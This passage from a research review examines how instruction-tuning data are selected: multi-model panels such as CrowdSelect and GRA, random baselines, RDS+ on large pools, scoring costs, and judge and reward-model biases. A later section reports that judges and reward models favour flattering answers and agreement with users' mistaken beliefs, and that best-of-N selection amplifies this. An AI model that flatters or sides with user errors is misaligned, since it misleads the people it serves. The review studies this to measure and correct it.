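Li, Yang and colleagues tested CrowdSelect's clustering step without the metrics by drawing instructions at random within each cluster. Over the four students, this averaged 6.45 on MT-Bench and 79.3 on Arena-Hard. Choosing by a single metric within each cluster averaged 6.44 and 80.6 across the three metrics, so the metrics added nothing on MT-Bench and little more than a point on Arena-Hard. The clustered random draw was well ahead of the ordinary random baseline, by 0.43 and 4.0 points. The paper doesn't specify which responses the clustered draw used, so this lead could be due to wider coverage or to better responses.

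The evidence is stronger for combining all three metrics. With the stated weights, the combination averaged 83.2 on Arena-Hard and beat the clustered random draw for all four students. On MT-Bench it averaged 6.28, below the random draw. But the researchers chose these weights using the same two tests. The nine settings they tried averaged 81.2 on Arena-Hard, 2.0 points above the clustered random draw, while the chosen setting was 3.9 points above it. About half the lead may come from choosing the best setting after seeing the results. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, a setting that favors easy instructions with low separability and high stability scored 84.8, only 0.7 points below the best setting.

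With full fine-tuning, the student trained on data selected with all three metrics scored 85.5 on Arena-Hard, 3 to 4 points above the 81.8 to 82.6 for single metrics with full fine-tuning and clustering. The paper's own ablation shows a larger advantage of 9 to 13 points because it compares 85.5 with single-metric scores of 72.9 to 76.8. Those lower scores match the ones from LoRA, a lighter kind of training that freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters.

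With LoRA, the three metrics also lost much of their advantage over random data. They beat the random baseline in 10 of 12 comparisons on MT-Bench but only 4 of 12 on Arena-Hard. For every student on Arena-Hard, at least one of the single-model methods InsTag and IFD beat all three metrics. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that LoRA training was less stable. They also tried DPO, SimPO and ORPO, which learn from pairs of better and worse responses. With these methods, the metrics beat random data in 13 of 18 comparisons and tied in one.

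The simplest alternative is to keep the pairs with the highest reward scores and ignore how the models compare. Li, Yang and colleagues tested this on the instruction-tuned Llama model with LoRA and three reward models. Selection by reward score beat the individual metrics in 12 of 18 comparisons. With one reward model, it reached 83.2 on Arena-Hard, while the individual metrics reached between 75.6 and 80.0. The paper doesn't compare selection by reward score with the full combination of metrics. Training on the pairs with the lowest reward scores cut the model's MT-Bench score from 6.2 to about 4, so reward scores evidently identify responses that would harm a student.

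### How far to trust the judge

All of these results depend on DeepSeek-V3's verdicts, so Li, Yang and colleagues had two researchers each check about 200 of them. Their judgments were consistent with DeepSeek-V3's 78% and 76% of the time on MT-Bench, and 84% and 87% of the time on Arena-Hard.

Two marks counted as consistent if they differed by no more than one step. This is a loose standard: two raters who chose evenly and at random would meet it 28% of the time on MT-Bench's ten-point scale and 52% of the time on Arena-Hard's five-step scale. A tie is consistent with a narrow win for either side, but narrow wins for opposite sides are not consistent with each other. The check makes it unlikely that the judge's marks were meaningless, but it can't confirm differences of a few tenths of a point between students.

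Li, Yang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 judge ten of the trained students, and its ranking was close to DeepSeek-V3's. The two judges are closely related models from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be. On both tests a judge sets the score, and no program checks whether an answer kept to requirements such as a word limit. CrowdSelect's results therefore show which answers a judge prefers, and a student could score higher without following precise instructions any better.

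### GRA's results

Gao and colleagues tested GRA on ten benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. They measured instruction following with IFEval, which is scored by a program. They started from three existing instruction datasets (Alpaca, WizardLM and Condor) and generated about 10,000 new pairs from each dataset per round, for five rounds. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the new pairs.

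The students scored much higher when trained on the new pairs than on the old datasets. With Alpaca as the starting dataset, for example, the Llama student's average rose from 45.88 to 52.14. Gao and colleagues also compared GRA with training on responses from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. Averaged over the three datasets, the Llama student scored 0.6 points lower with GRA's data, and the Qwen student scored 8.8 points higher.

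To find out what the panel contributed, they varied the reviewing for the Llama student and Alpaca:

| Reviewing | Average over ten tests |
|---|---|
| None | 51.18 |
| One reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B | 51.00 |
| Panel, with a majority vote on disputed pairs | 51.31 |
| Panel, with an adjudicator for disputed pairs | 52.14 |

About five-sixths of the improvement over Alpaca was there before any review. It came from having newer models write new instructions and responses. A single reviewer added nothing, and a panel that settled disputes by majority vote added only 0.13 points. The full system added 0.96, so nearly all of the panel's benefit depended on the adjudicator. (Gao and colleagues put the adjudicator's contribution at 0.73 points in the text, but their scores differ by 0.83.)

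A difference of one point could easily be noise here. The same student's average fell by 0.6 points between the second and third rounds of data and rose by 1.7 between the third and fourth, though each round only added more pairs from the same process. Gao and colleagues don't report repeated training runs.

The main results for GRA come from whichever of the five rounds had the highest test average. This gives GRA an unfair advantage in principle, but it made little difference. The final round was the best in four of the six combinations of student and dataset, and in the other two the reported round beat the final round by only about half a point.

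Another of their experiments seems to show a much larger benefit from using several models, but better selection may not be the cause. The Qwen student averaged 59.52 with GRA's random assignment of roles, compared with 52.07 when one Llama model filled every role. These versions differ in which models write the pairs as well as which models review them, and they may also differ in the amount of data. The score of 59.52 matches GRA's fourth round, which used about 40,000 pairs, and Gao and colleagues don't report how many pairs the other versions had. GRA's first round, with 10,000 pairs, gave only 52.23, so quantity could account for the whole gap. Five different models in fixed roles gave the worst result, 48.59, so variety among the models wasn't enough by itself.

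The IFEval scores, taken separately, give a more modest picture:

| Student | Starting dataset | Original data | GRA | Responses from Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 43.06 | 56.80 | 58.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WizardLM | 48.90 | 53.52 | 56.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Condor | 52.35 | 53.54 | 53.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 44.95 | 53.16 | 53.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WizardLM | 47.12 | 54.15 | 53.96 |
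| Qwen2.5-7B | Condor | 49.86 | 54.02 | 52.41 |

GRA's data improved instruction following in every case, by 1.2 to 13.7 points. On this test, the data were roughly as good as the 72-billion-parameter model's responses, since a score near 55% on 541 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points. The Qwen student trained on GRA's data had a large overall lead over the one trained on the larger model's responses, so that lead must come from the other tests. With Alpaca, for instance, it scored 65.4 on MMLU, compared with 37.4 for the other student.

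With Alpaca, adding more pairs raised the Llama student's IFEval score in every round, from 46.08 with the first 10,000 pairs to 56.80 with all of them. Gao and colleagues report only the ten-test average for the experiment on reviewing, so we can't tell whether the panel itself improved instruction following.

### One judge against several

The most useful experiment would filter the same pool with one judge and with several, keep the same number of pairs each time, and test the student models on instruction following. GRA's experiment on reviewing comes closest to this, while other studies each cover part of the question.

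A single judge can help if it is good enough. In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025), GPT-4o-mini compared an initial response to each instruction with a refined one, and the filter kept the pair only if GPT-4o-mini judged the refined response better. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 42.64% after training on 4,000 of these pairs, about the same as with the full dataset, which was more than twice as large. Random subsets and subsets chosen for varied wording did worse. GRA's single reviewer was a weaker model, and it scored each response alone instead of comparing two. Its failure may therefore be due more to a poor reviewer than to a general limit on single judges.

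However, filtering doesn't always help much. *FineInstructions* (2026) compares synthetic instructions with and without filtering by a judge, using two collections of source text. Filtering raised scores on MT-Bench-101, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 2.6 to 2.8 and from 3.6 to 3.9, but made no consistent difference on a second benchmark. When a judge compared the models, the one trained on filtered data won 46.5% of the time for one collection and 61.4% for the other.

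Adding judges can change the data only if they disagree with the first one. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) labelled 2,400 responses with one model, then relabelled them with three others. The labels determined which of two responses was better. The new labels preserved 91.7% of these preferences and reversed only 1.2%, and the rest presumably became ties or dropped out. With explicit criteria such as whether a legal answer is faithful to its source, a panel would have produced nearly the same training data as the original judge, with several times as much labelling.

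Judges differ more when the criteria are vague, as DS2's are. When Pang and colleagues repeated DS2's selection with different raters, before any correction, the choice of rater changed the Llama-3.1-8B student's average score by 1.4 to 3.8 points, depending on how many pairs they selected. That is more than GRA gained from its panel. A panel could therefore be worth using to guard against a bad rater, even if it never beats the best one. The rule for combining ratings still matters, as the poor results of Pang and colleagues' crude panel show.

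*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) shows the same trade-off in evaluation. On one task, a plain average of all judges scored 0.58, the best single judge 0.63 and a weighted combination 0.65. But the best judge varied by task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest at checking whether a summary was faithful to its source, but one of the weakest at checking whether it was complete.

*Learning What to Fail On* (2026) reports steady gains from adding judges, but on a classification task rather than instruction following. Its method generates examples for a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, and keeps only those that every judge approves. The classifier's accuracy was 91.02% with one judge, 91.49% with two and 92.13% with three, while the number of examples kept fell from 16,147 to 9,312 and then 6,438. Higher accuracy with 60% fewer examples is encouraging, but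 requiring three approvals is also stricter than requiring one, and a single judge with a higher threshold might have done as well. It is also not entirely clear from the description whether accuracy was measured on the full test set or only on examples that passed the filter. If only on those examples, accuracy would rise simply because the judges agreed on the easier ones.

The clearest training test of consensus concerns mathematics. Liu had a student write eight solutions to each of 6,000 school problems, then trained it on up to two solutions per problem whose final answer matched a target. The target was the student's own most common answer, the consensus answer of three other models, or the known correct answer. Consensus here means agreement over answers, with no scoring. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on harder competition problems (MATH-500) and on school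 problems like those used in training (GSM8K):

| Target | 1.5B student, MATH-500 | 1.5B student, GSM8K | 7B student, MATH-500 | 7B student, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | +9.0 | +3.7 |
| Consensus of three other models | +4.5 | −1.3 | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| Correct answer | +5.5 | +0.3 | +10.5 | +1.7 |

For the smaller student, consensus among the other models gave most of the benefit of correct answers on MATH-500 without any labels. The student's own majority answer worked much less well, probably because it repeats the student's systematic errors. The larger student made fewer such errors, and its own majority did about as well as the other models' consensus. Liu trained each version only once, so small differences mean little. On GSM8K, the larger student improved least with the correct answers, which suggests that single runs can vary by several points.

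Liu's experiment also doesn't compare the panel with a single other model. Two of the three models on the panel, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B, specialise in mathematics, and the answers of either one alone might have helped the smaller student just as much.

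## Does selection still beat a random sample when the data are large?

Most of the experiments so far chose from pools of 300,000 pairs or fewer. Developers of widely used models often train on hundreds of thousands or millions of pairs, taken from even larger pools. Two papers from 2024 cast doubt on selection, especially from large pools. Both repeated published methods under new conditions and found that few reliably beat a random sample.

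In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) selected modest samples of 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 pairs from each of four pools of 15,000 to 196,000, using AlpaGasus's ratings, DEITA, IFD or response length (longest first). They trained LLaMA-7B students on these samples and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of students trained on random samples. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection, and its lead was smaller at 10,000 pairs than at 5,000. On Dolly, the smallest pool, IFD was the best method at 5,000 pairs and the worst at 10,000. That reversal may mean little, because any two sets of 10,000 from a pool of 15,000 share at least half their pairs.

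They also drew random samples from the pairs that no method had chosen, and student models trained on these usually did worse than all the other students. So the methods do find useful examples, but an ordinary random sample also contains some of them.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, moved to larger pools: OpenHermes 2.5, with over a million pairs from 16 sources, and 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a record of people talking to ChatGPT. They used six methods to choose 10,000 examples and compared each with five random draws. Two of the methods aim for variety. DiverseEvol repeatedly adds the examples least like those it already has, and ZIP looks for a set that a file-compression program can't shrink much. These are the students' average scores, including IFEval:

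| Method | OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | OpenHermes, Llama-3-8B | WildChat, Qwen2-7B | WildChat, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, lowest to highest | 57.0 to 59.3 | 51.6 to 54.0 | 58.5 to 59.6 | 52.8 to 54.4 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Highest loss | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
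| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |

Of the 24 results, 5 beat all five random draws and 10 fell below all five. A sixth random draw would beat the other five one time in six, so chance alone would produce about four such wins. The test was unfair to LESS, though, because LESS needs examples of a target task and Xia and colleagues gave it 1,000 random examples from the pool instead.

Random baselines also vary. In the table, the five OpenHermes draws differ by more than two points for each student. *LESSER* (2026) found differences of up to 3.0 points between its own random subsets and those an earlier study had released. A two-point gain over a single random sample is therefore weak evidence that a selection method works.

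### Choosing from 5.8 million examples

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They collected all 5.8 million examples from the sources of TÜLU 2, an open instruction dataset. They trained Llama-2-7B on up to 2.5 million of these and tested it on seven tasks: general knowledge, school mathematics, reasoning, multilingual questions, programming, reading comprehension and open-ended requests.

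About 71% of the pool comes from a single source, so a plain random sample is mostly that source. Ivison and colleagues therefore added a balanced random sample, which takes equal numbers from each source until the small ones run out. These are the averages over the seven tasks:

| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
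| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | not run |
| Embeddings (NV-Embed) | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Embeddings (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

In the first two columns, the methods that use target examples chose a separate training set for each task. In the last column, one student model had to handle all seven tasks. When the pool grew but the number of selected examples stayed the same, both perplexity methods, IFD and one of the embedding methods did worse. LESS would have needed gradients for all 5.8 million examples at three points in training, which required too much compute.

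The winner, RDS+, needs between 8 and 500 examples of each target task. It runs a language model over every example in the pool and every target example, and takes the model's last-layer internal states, h₁ to h_L, one for each token. It then averages them with weights that rise along the text:

$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}$$

For a three-token text, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Later tokens get more weight because the model reads from left to right, so only the later states reflect the whole text. The average score in the first column would be 45.8 with equal weights and 45.4 with the last state alone.

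RDS+ measures how closely two texts match by the angle between their averages. It then goes through the target examples in turn, selecting for each one the most similar pool example not already selected. When there are several tasks, it also alternates between them. Alternating between tasks matters more than the weights. Averaging each example's similarity over all the tasks instead lowered the score from 50.9 to 47.9. Similarities were generally higher to the mathematics examples than to the open-ended requests, so an average would fill the set with mathematics.

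With 326,000 examples, RDS+ matched training on the whole pool (50.9 against 50.8), and with over a million it did better. However, RDS+ selected data using target examples that resembled the tests, which IFD and perplexity did not use. Ivison and colleagues checked the effect of this by using Arena-Hard prompts as the target examples instead, and the average was still 50.4. But when they selected 939,000 examples from a second pool, the 4.8 million behind TÜLU 3, using Arena-Hard prompts gave 67.3, far below the 74.7 from balanced random selection. With target examples that resembled the tests, RDS+ scored 76.1 on the second pool, 1.4 points above balanced random selection, compared with a lead of 3.4 points on the first.

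### Why gains shrink

Choosing 10,000 examples means keeping the top 5% of a pool of 200,000, but only the top 0.17% of a pool of 5.8 million. The stricter cutoff makes it more likely that faulty examples make up a large share of the selection, as they can with CrowdSelect's difficulty metric. Suppose that 1% of the examples are faulty, and that their scores have the same average as the rest but twice the spread. If both groups' scores follow a normal distribution, about 4% of the selected examples are faulty with the smaller pool and 37% with the larger one. The share rises even though the signal is no worse, because the method selects further into the tail, where faulty examples are more common.

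This would explain why selecting for high perplexity or IFD gave worse results when the pool was larger. RDS+ instead selects examples that closely match a set of target examples. A larger pool is more likely to contain a close match for each target, and a close match to a sensible example is usually sensible too.

Extreme scores also tend to come from one kind of text. The instructions that IFD selected from OpenHermes averaged only 42 tokens, perhaps because a short instruction does little to help a model predict the answer. IFD's selection from TÜLU 2's sources included a large share of conversations with ChatGPT. The student trained on that selection scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, a judged test of open-ended requests, but only 17.0 on reading comprehension. A student trained on balanced random data scored 43.2 on AlpacaEval and 87.9 on reading comprehension. Wordy answers may account for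 some of the gap in reading comprehension, since that test compares the answer's words with a reference. With only a judged test, as in the experiments on CrowdSelect, IFD's selection would have looked better than the random data.

*Rethinking Data Selection*, a different paper from 2026 with a similar title, measured the loss of variety by grouping the training data into clusters and comparing how a subset and the full set were spread over them. Random subsets always matched the full set best. Subsets that matched it less well tended to produce less accurate students, with rank correlations of −0.71 to −0.90. These correlations probably overstate the effect, because they seem to combine subsets of different sizes, and a larger subset will both match the full set better and produce a more accurate student.

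Forcing variety improves selection, but does not always make it better than a random sample. When Xia and colleagues took the highest-scoring examples from each cluster of OpenHermes instead of from the whole pool, selection by loss improved by 4.9 points for Llama and 3.2 for Qwen. Yet none of the four methods they applied within clusters reached the average of the random draws for either student. Choosing by length within clusters did better. It scored 56.2 for Llama, above every random draw, but made no difference for Qwen. *Rethinking Data Selection* reports more success with one random example from each of many small clusters. On 50,000 examples from TÜLU 3, this beat plain random choice in 11 of 15 comparisons and tied in one.

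Selection also has less to remove when the pool is cleaner. Han and Huang attribute their method's success with a tenth of Alpaca-GPT4 to redundancy and noise in the full set. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) got its best results by keeping 50% of one stronger dataset and 80% of another. In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, a model with 16 billion parameters averaged 83.3 over four tests after training on all of a company's two million examples, and 82.6 after training on a random 70,000 (3.5%). When a random sample comes that close to the full set, a selection method has little left to gain.

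### What the scoring costs

A selection method also has to justify the computation it uses. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, and about 6 for each token it trains on. Suppose that a developer scores each instruction K times with a model of N_s parameters, and that a student of N parameters would train for E epochs. If all the responses are equally long, then

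$$\frac{\text{cost of scoring the pool}}{\text{cost of training on the whole pool}} = \frac{K \cdot 2N_s}{E \cdot 6N} = \frac{K N_s}{3EN}$$

Scoring an example once with a model the size of the student takes one-sixth as much compute as training on it for two epochs. Scoring 5.8 million examples therefore takes as much compute as training on about 970,000. Ivison and colleagues assumed twice this much compute for scoring, without explaining why, and concluded that RDS+ becomes worthwhile at around 326,000 selected examples. But in their own timings, processing TÜLU 3's 4.8 million examples took 87 GPU-hours and training on 2.5 million took 496, so scoring an example took about an eleventh as much GPU time as training on it. RDS+ may therefore become worthwhile at fewer selected examples than they estimated.

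A panel is more expensive. If three judges the size of the student each read every response once, the ratio rises to 1/2. CrowdSelect has a reward model of 8 billion parameters score 19 responses to each instruction, for a student of 3 billion parameters that trains for three epochs:

$$\frac{19 \times 8}{3 \times 3 \times 3} \approx 5.6$$

Scoring the responses to 100,000 instructions, of which CrowdSelect keeps 1,000, thus takes as much computation as training the student on about 563,000 pairs. The responses also have to be generated, and generating those from the 405-billion-parameter model alone takes as much computation as training on another 1.5 million pairs. A developer starting from scratch could use the same computation to train the small student on the whole pool many times over.

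The comparison looks better for a larger student, since the ratio for scoring falls from 5.6 to 0.24 at 70 billion parameters. Developers can also reuse scores that don't depend on the student, as *Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) points out about its own labels. CrowdSelect's responses were already public. The cost of training on more data is not a useful comparison if that training doesn't improve the student.

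Diddee and Ippolito's prices show that selection without a panel can have the same problem. For their largest pool, training on everything cost $216, while computing IFD cost $427, DEITA $130 and ChatGPT's ratings $50. For Alpaca's 52,000 pairs, full training cost $15.60 and ChatGPT's ratings cost $12.66. Some methods need too much computation to be practical on a large pool. Xia and colleagues gave up on one that tests how well each example works as a demonstration in a prompt, after finding that it would need more than 2,000 hours on 40 GPUs.

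### When selection still pays

Researchers who defend selection reply that it should help in particular cases: when the pool is noisy, the budget is small, or the developer knows what the student model will be used for. The recent evidence is strongest for the last case. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) trains a small network to choose examples for school mathematics or programming from a pool of 197,000. Its selections beat random ones by 4.9 points on average, and RDS+ selections by about 2. In *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026), an AI agent adapts the selection to the developer's stated aim. It beat random choice in all 18 single-subject tests, by 3.5 to 9.9 points, for about $4 in fees per task.

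Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, are more cautious. They chose 500 to 10,000 examples for each of five target tasks and found that targeted selection usually helped with the smallest budgets. The advantage then faded, and random subsets often matched or beat popular methods. They also prove an upper limit on the advantage, whose main term shrinks in proportion to

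$$B^{-1/d}$$

where B is the number of selected examples and d is the number of dimensions in the representation. But with the 8,192 dimensions they use, going from 500 examples to 10,000 reduces this term by only 0.04%. They note that the data may effectively occupy far fewer dimensions. There may also be a simpler reason: a pool contains only so many examples relevant to a task, and a method that has used up the best ones has to take weaker matches.

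Three other 2026 papers report gains on large pools. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* found that RDS+ did no better than random choice on its two million examples. Both averaged 82.6 with 70,000 examples selected, and RDS+ averaged 82.3 against 82.6 for random choice with 100,000. Many dimensions of the internal states carry overlapping information, so the paper's own method first rescales them to be uncorrelated. This raised the averages to 84.0 and 83.9, above the score from training on all the data. But the method as described matches examples to the test questions, and the paper reports the better of two settings, so a developer should expect smaller gains.

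*H-MSAE* (2026) selects examples for quality and coverage, without relying on a target. At all three scales tested, models trained on the 50,000 examples it chose from TÜLU 3's 939,000 beat those trained on random subsets or on the full set. Its gains over rival methods were larger on subjective tests than on objective ones.

In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) used fixed rules to label the steps in worked solutions to reasoning problems, then selected solutions whose sequences of steps differed. On three public collections, this method beat random choice and four other methods in every comparison of average scores after later reinforcement learning. Selecting from about 2.1 million solutions took three hours on ordinary processors, while the methods that ran a language model over the pool needed 64 to 232 GPU-hours. This is good evidence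 that selection can work at scale, but the data were reasoning solutions, most of which had passed a check, rather than open-ended instructions.

### Has anyone tested several models at this scale?

None of these large-pool studies tested CrowdSelect, GRA or any other method that compares the answers or verdicts of different model families. The closest is Xia and colleagues' test of SelectIT. For the Qwen student, SelectIT combined ratings from two Qwen2 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and did slightly worse than the average random draw on both pools. These models barely count as a panel, because they come from one family and the larger one carried 82% of the weight. Pang and colleagues used a crude panel of three raters to choose from 300,000 examples, and the chosen data beat random data for one student but did worse for another.

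Zhang and colleagues used up to twelve models to write training data, not to select it. After practising mathematics, a student model that had first learned from twelve teachers' puzzle solutions solved 65% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 34% for a student that had learned from the same number of solutions by one teacher. This suggests that using several models as teachers can add useful variety, but it doesn't show whether several models are good at selecting data.

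A panel might handle a large pool better than a single scorer does, because an odd example that only one judge scores too highly is less likely to reach the top, but it would still select examples that every judge scores too highly. The compute needed for scoring would be easier to control, because a developer could use a method that needs little compute, such as RDS+, to shortlist a tenth of the pool and have the panel score only that. For CrowdSelect's small student, this would cut the compute for scoring from 5.6 times that of training on the whole pool to about 0.6 times.

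## Which preferences of judges and reward models pass into the selected data?

A scorer's top-ranked response tends to be better than the others, but it also tends to have more of anything else that raises the score. If a reward model scores long answers slightly higher, the selected answers will be longer than average, and a student trained on them will learn to write at that length. Some of a scorer's preferences match what users want, and others are side effects of its training.

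### Why the best of many magnifies a preference

Suppose that the responses to an instruction differ in quality q and length ℓ, that the two are unrelated, and that each is normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from its average. The reward score is quality plus a small bonus for length:

$$r = q + 0.3\,\ell$$

If a developer keeps the best-scoring of N responses, its expected length is

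$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_{\text{best}}] = \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{1 + 0.3^2}}\; e_N$$

where e_N is the expected value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. If the responses average 300 words, with a standard deviation of 100, the kept responses look like this:

| Candidates | Average quality of the kept response | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 300 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 316 |
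| 5 | 1.11 | 333 |
| 19 | 1.77 | 353 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 372 |

With 19 candidates, as in CrowdSelect, the selected responses are 53 words longer than average. Selection raises quality much more than length, so it is still worthwhile, but the student model also learns to write longer responses.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for any trait. Let g be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be the share of possible responses that score no higher than this one. Then choosing the best of N changes the trait's frequency by

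$$\mathbb{E}_N[g] - \mathbb{E}[g] = N\,\text{Cov}\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

Suppose half the responses contain a list, and the average U is 0.55 for those with lists and 0.45 for the rest. Choosing the better of two then raises the share with lists from 50% to 55%. The covariance is zero if every candidate has the trait or none does, so selection can make an existing trait more common but can't introduce a new one. Responses from 19 different models probably vary more in style than 19 samples from one model, so the scorer's preferences can change the style of the selected data more.

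In the length example, quality and length rise in fixed proportion, however many candidates there are. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) analyses a worse case, in which the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of correct ones. Suppose correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones score 0 with a standard deviation of 2. With two of each, the highest-scoring correct answer averages 1.56 and the highest-scoring wrong one 1.13. With ten of each, the averages are 2.54 and 3.08, so the developer will usually keep a wrong answer. The scorer's errors cause this problem, not the practice of keeping the highest-scoring answer, since *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for this kind of selection.

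*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) tested four reward models on responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With all four, the share of chosen responses with bold text or lists rose as the number of candidates grew. Even with the one reward model trained on data deliberately biased towards both, the increases were moderate, from 42.8% to 51.9% for bold text and from 57.1% to 64.4% for lists.

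A developer can try to remove a length bonus by estimating how much the score rises with length and subtracting that amount. In the example above, this would recover the true quality. But if quality itself rose by 0.2 for each standard deviation of length, the estimate would be 0.5 instead of 0.3, and the correction would also subtract the real gain in quality. Comparing only responses of similar length avoids the need for this estimate but leaves fewer candidates to choose from.

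### Lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features one at a time. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote it again without the feature. Comparing the two rewrites keeps the effects of rewriting itself out of the result. Three people voted on each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

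The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. People liked the lists too, so the reward models disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of those pairs. But on both vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than choosing at random. The judges preferred the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models preferred it slightly less often than people did. A developer who selects data with a judge may therefore end up with more flattery in it than one who selects with a reward model.

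The four reward models learned from preference data collected by Skywork, which also made the reward model that CrowdSelect seems to use for its main results. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from those data, people chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one response contained a list. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. The reward models seem to have amplified these weak patterns. On the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

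Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra comparisons in which the worse response also had one of the five features. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models now undervalued features that people liked. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Retraining therefore works best for features that the scorer clearly overrates, and developers need human votes to identify those features. The researchers trained no student models, so their results don't show how much of each preference a student would learn.

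Flattery does more harm when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken belief to factual questions, as in "I think the answer is Dar es Salaam but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it. Reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of many responses made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Most synthetic instructions probably contain no mistaken belief, so a dataset's average quality would hardly reveal the problem, but a student model learns how to respond to a user's mistake from the few that do.

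### Do judges prefer their own responses?

A judge that often votes for its own responses may be right that they are better. It may also vote for its worse responses because it can't tell that they are worse. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations from self-preference. The study took cases where the judge's own response was worse, replaced it with an equally poor response from another model, and measured how much the judge's vote changed.

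Some judges do favor their own responses, but much of what researchers had called bias was ordinary error on questions the judge found difficult. After accounting for this error, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would report remained across 37,448 comparisons. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior responses an average 39.1% probability of being better, but only 6.8 percentage points of that came from the responses being its own. For Gemma-2-9B, it was 22.9 of 43.5 points.

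Authorship labels also affect judges' scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), judges scored selections instead of written text, so that writing style couldn't reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whoever had really made it. Hiding authorship is therefore an easy precaution, though the style of real responses may still influence the judge. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that both style and the judge's post-training data affected self-preference.

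Judges also favour responses from models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare responses from all four, but no judge assessed its own responses. The study kept the responses the same and changed the judge, so a strong family's good responses couldn't be mistaken for bias. Each family's responses got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other three. Familiarity may partly explain this. The judges assigned each token of text from their own family about twice the probability they assigned to tokens of other text, and accounting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%.

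A developer can balance the panel of judges across model families or leave out judges related to the teacher. In this experiment, the choice of panel changed 18.5% of outcomes relative to a balanced one. Swapping the order of the two responses had a larger effect, changing the winner in 55.4% of cases, so a developer should fix that first by judging every pair in both orders, as Arena-Hard does.

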